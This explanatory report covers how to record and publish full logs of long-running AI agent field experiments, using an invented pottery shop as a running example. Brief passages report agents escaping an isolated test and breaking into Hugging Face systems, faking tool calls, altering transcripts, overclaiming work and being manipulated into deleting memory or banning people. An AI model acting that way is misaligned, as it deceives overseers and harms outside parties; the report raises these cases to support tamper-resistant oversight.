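# Recording and publishing the full logs of long-running AI agent experiments

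## What a run record is and why field experiments need one

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools, for example to send an email, open a web page or pay a bill. The scaffold, sometimes called the harness, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. Most tests of agents take place in closed environments that a research team can reset. In a field experiment, the agent acts in a real setting, among people, websites and markets that the team does not control.

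Several such experiments have put agents in charge of small businesses. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) describes two of them. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs later gave an agent a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco. In April 2026 Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent built on Google's Gemini. The agent advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

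A long-running field experiment with an AI agent usually happens once. Anyone who later wants to know why the agent did something, or whether the team described it fairly, has to rely on what the team recorded at the time.

The running example in this report is an invented small online pottery shop, which one agent runs for 30 days. The scaffold calls the model 200 times a day, or 6,000 times in all. The agent has email, a browser and a payment account, and it deals with 400 outside people, mostly customers and suppliers.

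### One step, starting from a customer's email

On day 12 a customer writes that her bowl arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The model has no inbox, so the scaffold fetches the message and puts it into a long text with the agent's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, earlier messages and some notes from the agent's memory. This text, with any images, is the context, which is everything the model receives in that call. The scaffold has to assemble the context again for each call. Anthropic's API, for instance, is stateless, so the software sends the full conversation history with every request.

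The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the tool looks up the customer's order. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The scaffold runs the lookup and puts the result (one bowl, $38, delivered yesterday) into the next request to the model. A step is one call to the model, together with any tool calls in its reply and their results. In the next steps, the model might call tools to refund the $38, then email the customer, then save a note in memory. The steps continue until the model replies without a tool call. A run's trajectory is its ordered sequence of steps.

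Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give this a formal definition. Let C₁ be the first context, Gₖ the text that the model generates at step k, and Rₖ the response from the environment. A run of K steps then has the trajectory

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where ⊕ joins texts end to end. Later contexts do not appear in the formula because the scaffolds in the study only ever append: each context is simply everything that came before. The definition covers only scaffolds of that type, and a shop that runs for a month probably won't have one. Its history outgrows what the model can take in, so the scaffold drops old material or replaces it with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. After that, nobody can work out what the model had in front of it at call 3,000 just by joining up the messages. Someone has to have saved it.

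The Stockholm café's agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that the agent loses track of past orders once they drop out of its context. That explanation is plausible, but testing it requires a record of the agent's exact context when it placed each order.

Even a perfect trajectory may not show what happened in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, even though the airline's database has no reservation. In the pottery shop, the trajectory includes the email promising $38, but it is the payment company's ledger that shows whether the customer got the money. The run record therefore means the trajectory plus everything a reader needs to interpret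 it: the model and scaffold configuration, the memory, outside events, human interventions and the files the agent produced.

Even a very large log needs these extra parts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, gigabytes of messages would be insufficient if the record had no model version or bank statement.

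### Why nobody can run the month again

An outsider who doubts the team's account of the shop would struggle to check it by running the experiment again. The 400 people have already dealt with the shop, and a different 400 would send different emails on different days. Competitors will have changed their prices. Kapoor and colleagues add that the internet keeps accumulating hints and finished solutions that an agent can look up, and that future agents could come across descriptions of the evaluation itself. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists search indexes, tool versions, timeouts and retry policies among the technical conditions that vary. Packing the agent's software into a container, a sealed copy of its environment, does not help if outside services can still change.

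The model used in an experiment can also become unavailable. The first Project Vend shop, in 2025, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic retired that model on 19 February 2026, and requests to it now fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company promises only 60 days' notice for public models and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make old models available again eventually. Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 2025, lasted 14 months, until 30 November 2026. At that pace, the San Francisco store will lose at least two models before its lease ends. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice and sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. It will shut down its GPT-5 and o3 models on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o in January 2027.

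A model can also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. They cite a test of prime number recognition on which the results of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so research on them has, in the paper's word, expired. Some providers also use routers that switch the underlying model depending on the query, so the user may not know which model answered (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026).

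Models with downloadable weights avoid much of this, since a team can keep a copy and run the same version years later. Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to report their hardware and software, because both affect the output. Keeping a copy of the model also doesn't let a team reproduce how the customers behaved.

Cost also rules out repeating these experiments many times. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at about $1,000 for an agent that published an iPhone app and about $20,000 for one that wrote a C compiler. The Stockholm café spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in its first month and made $5,700 in sales. Time may be the tighter limit. Running ten pottery shops one after another would take ten months, by which time the model may be close to retirement, and ten shops running at once might compete for the same customers.

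Finally, agents behave differently each time they run, even with the same setup. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times in each of twelve configurations on 500 software-repair tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. Within a configuration, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. This should in theory make a model deterministic, but the variation remained because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. Anthropic has since removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its interface. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences grew into different strategies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools that always return the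 same answer, so that any remaining variation came from the model, and agents still behaved inconsistently.

If each of the shop's 6,000 calls over the month had a 99.9% chance of coming out exactly as before, the chance of repeating the whole run would be 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400. Even this overestimates the chance, because it assumes that the customers would do the same things again.

Agents' results are not random despite this variation. A spread of a few percentage points is modest for a total over 500 tasks, but individual outcomes vary more. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds, two agents tried every world again with fresh noise in the data. They repeated an earlier success in 49 of 70 cases and turned an earlier failure into a success in only 16 of 250. The first result was therefore a good guide to the second, but 30% of the successes were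 not repeated. A field experiment has only one outcome, so this variation cannot average out. If a second pottery shop lost money where the first made a profit, nobody could tell whether the first report was wrong or the second shop was unlucky.

### Rerunning and reanalysing

A rerun produces new evidence about how a setup tends to behave. Reanalysis uses the log of a past run to check a claim about that run or to answer a question the team did not ask. For example, only the original log can show whether the agent looked up the order before it refunded the bowl, and running a hundred new shops would not help. But the log of one run, however complete, is nearly useless for estimating how often such an agent would make a profit. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit and say that open-world evaluations are not suited to comparing the accuracy of different models.

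One run can show that something happened at least once. Michaelov and colleagues consider even a closed commercial model sufficient for this kind of existence proof, whereas general claims about how a model performs require a stable version. So a claim such as "an agent answered a month of customer email without human help" can still hold after the model is retired, but only if the record lets an outsider check that nobody helped.

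If the team saved the full context of the refund step, a researcher can also send that context to the model a hundred more times and count how often it grants the refund. This partial rerun covers only a single decision and works only while the model remains available.

### Records never kept and rules never stated

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) distinguishes recording failures from reporting failures, which are easily confused. In the paper's terms, a "rollout" is the record of one episode of an agent's interaction with its environment. A "view" is the part of that record that a given analysis reads, and a "reporting rule" is the procedure that turns the view into a published result. In a recording failure, nobody preserved the rollout. In a reporting failure, the rollout may exist, but the researchers did not state the view and reporting rule behind their result.

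Recording failures can be as small as one missing field. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes trials of a tool that guides coding agents in rebuilding apps. Nobody logged the exact model version used in the trials with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and nobody can recover it, so the paper names only the model's tier. At the other extreme, a team keeps its final figures and deletes everything else. Masters and colleagues observe that interesting questions often come up only after researchers have watched systems fail in unexpected ways, and by then the records that could answer them are gone. A later group can sometimes pay to produce new records for a benchmark, but not for the pottery shop.

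As an example of a reporting failure, suppose the shop received 50 complaints. The agent settled 40 and declared another 6 closed, but those 6 customers wrote again. The other 4 emails never reached the agent because the email tool was down. The share of complaints resolved is 80% if all 50 count, 87% if the team leaves out the 4 that the agent never received, and 100% if the team also counts the 6 as resolved. All three figures come from the same log, and the team could publish any of them in a blog post without lying. Benchmarks have the same problem. Masters and colleagues moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points by changing only the counting rule.

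Losing the log is harder to repair than failing to state the rule. Anyone with access to a surviving log can apply another rule years later. Without the log, a stated rule tells readers how the team got the 87%, but they can't check it.

A write-up with chosen excerpts fixes neither problem, though it can seem to because the reader sees the agent's actual words. Field experiments often reach the public in this form. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, remarked that such experiments often produce amusing anecdotes and repeated one in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The story is worth having, but it leaves out how many sensible orders the agent placed that week and whether anyone had told it about the kitchen.

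Twenty quoted steps from the pottery shop would be a third of one percent of the run. Someone chose them by a rule, perhaps that they were funny or made the agent look capable, and write-ups seldom state that rule. Readers can't see the other 5,980 steps, and even a team acting in good faith may not have read them. Kapoor and colleagues note that transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for people to review thoroughly, and that automated analysis is not guaranteed to find everything that matters. One of their reasons for releasing logs is that people outside the team can look for what it missed.

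## Recording the model, what it was shown and what it did

Outsiders can find what a team missed only if each step in the log records more than the conversation. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in a step: the agent's reasoning, its response, its actions and what the environment returns. This list covers what the agent did but omits which model was running and what input it was given, both of which can change during a run.

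Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a longer list. They work at the software company JFrog and designed their session log mainly for coding agents, so that a company could trace a code change to the agent run that produced it. They also outline a version for customer support. In their example, the agent looks up an order, applies a 14-day refund policy and refuses the refund, all within 17 seconds. The paper describes a design but does not report on its use. The table compares the log's fields with what a month-long field experiment needs.

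| What to record at each step | Question that nobody can answer without it | Field in Kainan and Hershman's session log |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Which model did the team mean to study? | `inferenceProvider`, optional |
| Model reported | Which model answered? | `resolved`, optional |
| Provider and endpoint | Who served the model, and in what form? | Only as a prefix to the model's name |
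| Settings | Did the model have the same room to reason on day 30 as on day 1? | None |
| Scaffold name and version | Did the team's own software change during the run? | `harness.name` and `harness.version`, required |
| Exact request | What did the model have in front of it? | The submitted prompt only |
| Reasoning and its form | Did the model not reason, or did the provider hide it? | `agentThought`, with no field for its form |
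| Stop reason | Did the model finish, or refuse? | None |
| Tool call with all its inputs | What exactly did the agent ask for? | `preToolUse` |
| Full result or error | Did it happen? | `postToolUse` |
| Retries | How many times did the request go out? | None |
| Start and end times | What did the agent know when it acted? | One time per event, required |
| Parent agent | Which agent gave the order? | `parentSessionId`, optional |

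"None" means that the design does not require a field, though an event may still include anything extra that the scaffold produces. A log could therefore satisfy the proposal without naming a model. A company looking for the source of faulty code might not need the name, but it is one of the first things a reader needs in an experiment on what a model can do.

### The model requested and the model that answered

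Every request to a provider specifies a model, and the response usually includes a model name too. The two names mostly match, but recording only one name at the start of the run can miss cases where they differ.

Some model names are moving aliases, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists releases or updates of the version behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. If the pottery shop had opened in mid-September using this alias, its model would have changed about three weeks later.

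You can't reliably tell from a model name's format whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is one fixed model. The log therefore needs to include the full identifier returned with each response.

A model's behaviour can change even when its identifier is fixed. Anthropic guarantees that the weights stay the same but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, with minor effects on behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded how well they understood images, without changing their names. An agent judging customers' photos of cracked bowls would have done it worse on 24 September than on 26 September, and a later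 reader could tell only from the date of a step whether it ran before or after the fix. A team can save the provider's changelog for the month along with the run.

A provider may also answer with a different model on purpose. Many newer Claude models have safety classifiers that decline certain requests, sometimes harmless ones. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that passes a declined request to another model within the same call, so Claude Opus 4.8 may answer a request sent to Claude Fable 5. The response then lists Opus 4.8 in its model field, and a marker in the content shows the handover. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic can send later requests in that conversation straight to Opus 4.8. Those responses contain no marker, because no model declined anything, so only the model field and the usage figures show the change. A scaffold that saves only the text of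 each reply loses both.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, handles this well. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* lists separate fields for the model requested, the model that answered and the number of requests that fell back. It also states that a fallback response does not show which kind of refusal triggered it, while Anthropic's page shows the category inside the handover marker. The two pages may describe different versions of the interface. A team that saves the raw response as well as the parsed fields will have the category if the response contains it.

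Without a fallback, a refusal arrives as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" rather than as an error. UK AISI warns that an unnoticed refusal typically scores zero in a test, the same as a failed attempt. In the shop, it would look as if the agent had ignored a customer.

A mismatch can also surprise the user. In February 2026 a user of OpenAI's coding agent noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on its logs and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in a response (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). One forum post is weak evidence about how often this happens, but it shows that logged responses can reveal a mismatch.

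### When the reported name is wrong

The model name that a provider reports may be false. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints, the addresses where a service offers a model, from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Failing the fingerprint test suggests that a service substituted another model but doesn't prove it, and the audit did not cover the other 14 services. Still, Zhang and colleagues make a good case that researchers should disclose the endpoint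 they used.

Better-known providers also make changes without announcing them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each model gave to the first token of its reply. The monitor flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a 30-day run has about a 7% chance of at least one change. Rates varied widely by provider, from none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new server set-up, and no provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details.

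Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights. A team that rents such a model from a hosting company does not control what runs. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared the programs that run these models and found that Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points below the reference on a maths benchmark when run on Ollama. Providers of the same model can also offer different variants and context windows (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026), so an agent might lose the start of a long email thread with one provider but not another.

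*Token Arena* (2026) ranks endpoints instead of models, where an endpoint is a combination of provider, model, product tier, numerical precision, decoding settings and region. It reports quality differences of 4 to 12 percentage points on maths and code between endpoints of the same model. Any log could sensibly include these six items, although a provider may not disclose the numerical precision it uses. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) fixed two providers for each of two open-weight models and confirmed that the provider tag matched on all 200 runs.

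A log of ordinary steps cannot rule out that the provider sometimes substituted another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that if a provider replaced one response in ten with a cheaper model's, no single response would reveal it. Its statistical test on batches of responses detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *AgentProv* (2026) instead gives a model a few small tasks and a set of tools, then compares the tools it picks with those a trusted copy picks.

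The shop should send a few fixed test prompts to the same endpoint throughout the month and save the answers, because nobody can send them afterwards. Sending "x" every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but that test needs token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output and reports trying it on 131 endpoints.

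### Settings

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI currently lists seven levels, from "none" to "max". Developers can now change the level mid-conversation with GPT-6 Astra, so recording a single value for the whole run is no longer enough.

The log needs to record default settings too, because the provider can change them. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. A team that never touched the setting would have run its agent at lower effort for about five weeks, and a log that left the effort blank would not show the change.

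GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so the log should have "not available" in that field. If the field were blank, readers couldn't tell whether the setting was unavailable or somebody forgot to record it.

### The exact request

Small edits to the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, can affect its performance. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A log would not show such an edit if it included only the first version of the system prompt or linked to a file that the team keeps changing.

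Tool definitions change as well. Since 30 October, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace the tools in a running session. If the shop's agent stops offering refunds on day 20, a reader needs to know whether it still had a refund tool.

Many teams instead save a chat view, a readable conversation that software puts together afterward, which can differ from what the model received. Another fault in Claude Code shows how. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the software keep clearing it on every turn after that. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its course, and users complained of forgetfulness and odd tool choices. A chat view that still showed all the earlier reasoning would have made these choices look like poor judgement by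 the model. Even with the source code, Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

In this case the instruction to discard the reasoning was in a header, a line the scaffold sends to the provider alongside the main text of a request. A log should therefore include the headers, with passwords and keys removed. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, saves both the assembled context and the request as it leaves the machine.

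Even the full request does not always match what the model reads. When a conversation moves to a fallback model, Anthropic drops reasoning blocks that the new model cannot read. OpenAI's Agents API manages the conversation itself, including compaction, which now runs in the background by default. A team that chooses such a service gives up part of its record for convenience. That may be acceptable for an ordinary product, but it looks like a poor choice for an experiment that nobody can repeat. Running an agent through a consumer product whose system prompt someone else controls has the same problem. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that altered system prompts reached Grok on the social network X three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates.

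### What form the reasoning takes

Modern models usually produce reasoning before they reply or call a tool. A log may hold the raw text of that reasoning, a summary, an encrypted block that only the provider can read, or nothing. If it holds nothing, either the model did not reason at that step or the provider left the text out. Readers can tell these cases apart by the number of reasoning tokens, which many providers report for billing.

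Each piece of reasoning in a log should be labeled with its form, such as raw text or summary. Kainan and Hershman's `agentThought` event has no such label, and they describe its content only as the chain of thought. A reader who mistakes a summary for raw text could conclude, for example, that the agent never considered a customer's photo, when the summary may just have left it out. Companies often hide the raw reasoning of closed models to protect commercial secrets, so Huo and colleagues' statement that trajectories are available for any agent is only partly true for those models.

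A team might try to get round this by asking the agent to write its private thoughts into the log, but newer Claude models may refuse. Anthropic treats requests for verbatim reasoning as a ground for refusal, and its examples include a scratchpad section and a "reasoning" field in a tool's inputs. There is no recommended fallback for this kind of refusal, so the logging feature could stop the shop from running. The agent may still give a short explanation of each refund. The log should label it as written on request, because it is different from the reasoning that led to the refund.

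A team should keep encrypted blocks in their original positions, even though they look useless. Anthropic rejects some continued conversations if the handover marker between two models' reasoning blocks has moved or is missing. A researcher would need the blocks intact to send the saved refund step to the model again.

### Tool calls, results and retries

The log should include each tool call with all its inputs, exactly as the model wrote them. A reader can't tell from "Agent issued refund" whether the amount was $38 or $380.

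Logs tend to lose the most information from tool results, which can be very long. Suppose a supplier's price list has 400 lines and the scaffold passes only the first 100 to the model. The agent then orders clay at a bad price because the better offer was on line 350. If the log holds only the full list, readers will think the agent was careless. If it holds only the first 100 lines and doesn't mention the cut, they will think the order was sensible and never learn of the better offer. The log needs to include the full result and how much of it the model received.

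Retries matter most when an agent handles payments. If the payment service does not respond within 30 seconds, the scaffold may send the refund again without the model seeing the retry. If both requests go through, the customer receives $76 instead of $38. The trajectory then shows one call, while the bank statement shows two payments. Without a record of the retry, nobody can tell whether the agent, the scaffold or the payment company made the mistake.

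The log needs to record when each tool call started and ended, with an identifier that links each result to its call. Timings were easy to reconstruct when an agent made a call and waited for the result. Agents can now make several calls in parallel, and GPT-6 Astra can keep working while a tool runs and receive the result later, so readers can no longer work out what the agent knew when it acted from the order of the calls alone.

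GPT-6.1 Sol can also pass work to sub-agents within a single request, and a sub-agent may see only part of the instructions. If a sub-agent orders 50 kg of glaze, a log that links it to the main agent shows whether the main agent specified 50 kg or 5 kg. OpenAI lets a second model approve or deny some tool requests, so when a call is stopped, the log should record who or what stopped it.

Existing software can do all of this. NVIDIA's *Harness Conformance* reports results for eight scaffolds in scripted situations, such as a failed tool, an overloaded server and a model that returns an error. The checks cover the saved requests, responses, timings and parent links, and compare each recorded tool result with an independent witness. All eight scaffolds passed the nine top-priority scenarios, though three recorded compaction inadequately.

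### Why the agent's own account is only a claim

A reader has to check an agent's message about a refund against the payment tool's result, as with the flight booking for which no reservation existed. Huo and colleagues point out that an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently and carry on. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* compared agents' reports on a set of files with the files whose content had entered their context, and recorded whether an agent with unread files admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed to have read everything. This comparison requires a log of what each tool returned.

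The log of a call is sometimes unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. They conclude that a collector outside the agent's reach should record the log, because an agent with write access could alter its own transcript.

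In the sample log in *Agentic process evidence*, a coding agent reports that it has added a feature to a file. The log also includes a hash of the file, a code computed from its contents, and the value is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. This is surely a placeholder in an invented example, but in a real log it would mean that the agent had written nothing. The sample also includes a call to read the company's development guidelines without a result, so a reader could not tell whether the agent ever received them.

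### One step of the pottery shop, written out

Here is a record of the step in which the shop's agent handles the refund for the cracked bowl.

```
step             2317
time             day 12, 14:06:31 to 14:07:07
agent            main (no parent)
scaffold         shop-agent 1.4.2
endpoint         Anthropic API, called directly
model_requested  claude-fable-5
model_reported   claude-opus-4-8
settings         effort: high; temperature: not available
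request          2317-request.json (body and headers, keys removed)
reasoning        form: summary
                 "The order is real and recent. Policy allows a refund."
text             "I've refunded the $38. Next I'll email the customer."
tool_call        refund {order: 1172, amount: 38.00, currency: USD}
attempts         1: no answer after 30 s; 2: answered after 1 s
tool_result      {status: "held_for_review", refund_id: "R-501"}
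stop_reason      tool call
```

Forty minutes earlier, in the same conversation, a supplier had asked about a toxic glaze powder. A safety classifier declined that request, and Opus 4.8 took over and was still answering when the agent came to the refund. The model wrote "I've refunded the $38" in the same reply as the tool call, before the scaffold had contacted the payment company, so the statement was premature. The payment company then held the refund for review.

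Without `model_reported` and `tool_result`, the record would still look complete, but a reader would conclude that Fable 5 refunded a customer in 36 seconds, when in fact Opus 4.8 requested a refund that did not go through.

Both errors would lead to others. A researcher who reran the saved step on Fable 5 would compare the answers with a choice that Fable 5 never made. Someone counting complaints would count this one as settled. When the customer writes again on day 15 to ask where her money is, the reader would think she was trying to get paid twice.

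## Recording memory as it changes

By the time the customer asks about her refund on day 15, the shop's agent has made roughly 600 more calls, and the refund step has probably dropped out of its context. The agent now depends on its memory, which is whatever it or the scaffold has stored for later use. Memory changes throughout a run, so readers cannot use a copy from the last day to explain what the agent did on day 15.

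### How information outlasts the context

OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that connects a model to email, chat and a computer's files. When a conversation fills about 75% of the model's context window, OpenClaw compacts it by keeping the latest messages word for word and replacing the older ones with a summary of at most 16,000 characters by default. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the built-in summarizer reads at most 160,000 characters of the old conversation, or about 40,000 tokens. With a window of a million tokens, compaction starts at about 750,000 tokens, so the summarizer may read only about a twentieth of what it replaces.

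The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. Cloudflare's agent framework similarly keeps every message in a database and gives the model summaries.

A log should include each summary and the name of the model that wrote it, because OpenClaw can switch to another model if the usual one refuses to summarize a conversation. If the summary takes too long, OpenClaw can remove the old messages without summarizing them. Some OpenAI connections return an encrypted checkpoint instead of readable text, and a team that plans to publish its log should probably turn this off in OpenClaw's settings. OpenClaw can also trim old tool results from a request without saving the trimmed version, so only a copy of the request shows what the model received.

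Agents can also write notes for themselves. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes a public experiment in which more than 15 agents pursue goals together in a group chat. After every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages an agent to write down everything it should remember. The scaffold then adds this note to the agent's memory and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent shortens it and can lose facts. For example, an agent sometimes drops the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. A reader who had every version of the memory could find the rewrite that dropped the account.

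A searchable store can hold far more than the context. In AI Village, an agent can ask a question about a past period, and another model reads the chat from those days and writes an answer. The log must include that answer, because nobody can recover its wording from the chat.

*Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), shows that agent memory has no standard design, so the run record has to describe the design the team used.

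### OpenClaw's memory files

OpenClaw stores memory in plain text files, and its *Memory overview* says there is "no hidden state" beyond what is on disk. The table combines the file lists in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* and *Agent workspace*.

| File | Contents | Who writes it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md`, `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md` | Instructions, personality and name | People, partly through a setup dialogue | Every session |
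| `USER.md` | The user's preferences and projects | Background process, or the agent at the user's request | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| `MEMORY.md` | Long-term facts and decisions | Background process, or the agent at the user's request | The main private session but not group chats, up to 20,000 characters by default |
| `memory/YYYY-MM-DD.md` | Notes for one day | The agent | When it looks them up, or after a manual reset |
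| `DREAMS.md` | Summaries of changes to memory | Background process | Never |

Just before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important facts to the day's notes. This turn uses a private copy of the conversation, so its messages don't appear later in the main one. The log needs to include this turn because an agent can easily make a mistake when it reduces a long conversation to a few lines.

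The background process, called dreaming in OpenClaw, runs on a schedule. It picks out notes that have proved useful and merges them into `MEMORY.md`. This happens outside any conversation with a customer, so a log of conversations would not include it.

The file on disk can also be longer than the version in the model's context. If `MEMORY.md` grows to 25,000 characters, the model receives at most 20,000 of them under the default settings, so a reader who finds a fact in the file can't assume that the model received it.

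OpenClaw's current documentation lists only people as writers of the instruction files, but *Memory provenance and deletion* warns that a session can edit workspace files if its tools permit it. Agents had more freedom in early 2026, when 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents for *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues). Those agents could change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. A team should therefore track instruction files the same way as memory and record which version of the scaffold it ran.

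### Why the final memory is not enough

To explain something the agent did on day 20, a reader needs the full memory as it stood then and the part of it that reached the model, which is in the saved request. Suppose the agent quoted a customer an old price, and the old price was in the request. The full memory from day 20 would show whether the agent or its search missed another note with the new price, or whether nobody had saved the new price.

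By day 30 of an experiment, the agent may have edited or deleted its earlier notes. In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to delete its memory files, including its records of people it had dealt with. A copy from the end of the study would have lacked the deleted files, but the team also kept a daily record of edits.

Another outsider persuaded the same agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. The text was in an online document that the outsider could edit, and the agent's memory file held only a link to it. Shapira and colleagues report that the outsider later added a list of banned members to the document, and the agent removed them from the server. The memory file could have stayed the same throughout. When memory contains a link, the log should include a copy of the linked page each time the agent opens it.

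Repeating a search on the final memory may not give the original results either. OpenClaw multiplies each note's relevance by an importance score and by a recency factor of 2^(−a/30), where a is the note's age in days. Aging doesn't change the order of two existing notes, because both scores shrink by the same proportion, but notes added later can rank above them. On day 30, the factor is 0.57 for a note from day 6 and 0.95 for a note from day 28. With equal importance scores, the newer note ranks higher even if it is only two-thirds as relevant.

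Recall also depends partly on chance. One type of automatic recall in OpenClaw times out after one second, so if the storage is slow, the model answers without the memories it would have added. The log therefore needs to record what each search returned and which memories the scaffold added automatically.

### Snapshots, logged changes or both

The simplest way to preserve the history is to copy the whole memory at every step. A reader who wants to know what it contained at step 3,900 can open the copy from that step. For the pottery shop, this would produce 6,000 copies, most identical to the one before. Comparing two copies would show what had changed but not who changed it.

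Alternatively, a team can save the starting memory and log every change, with its time, the file, the writer and the text before and after. This takes less space and shows where each note came from. If M₀ is the starting memory and d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes, the memory after n changes is

Mₙ = dₙ(… d₂(d₁(M₀)) …)

The weakness of this method is that one missing change can make every later state wrong.

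OpenClaw's own records are not complete enough for this. It saves the previous text of `MEMORY.md` whenever dreaming rewrites the file, but edits by the agent or a person can bypass that process. It records who wrote to a file, but only for the latest write. It usually sets up a new workspace in Git, software that stores versions of files, but the team's instructions determine when Git saves a version. If the agent adds a false note and deletes it before the next save, the note won't appear in Git. OpenClaw makes no copy of its own at compaction.

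OpenClaw also labels some notes by origin and keeps the ones from untrusted sources out of `MEMORY.md`. The label partly depends on whether a tool declares that its result came from the network. If an email tool doesn't declare this, a note based on a stranger's email could pass as the agent's own.

For a month-long run, the best choice is probably a full snapshot every day plus a log of all changes in between. A separate program should watch the memory folder, so that it catches changes by the agent, the background process and the team alike. A reader can then rebuild the memory at any model call:

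1. Find the time when the scaffold sent the request.
2. Load the last snapshot from before that time.
3. Apply the logged changes in order and stop at the time of the request. This gives the memory as it stood then.
4. To check the log, continue on a separate copy until the next snapshot and compare the two. If they differ, the log has missed a change, and the rebuilt memory may be wrong.
5. Open the saved request to see which parts of the memory reached the model.

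With daily snapshots, a missed change affects at most one day of the reconstruction. The scaffold can narrow this further by logging a hash of the memory folder with each request, so that readers can check the rebuilt memory for that exact call.

### How much one sentence of memory can matter

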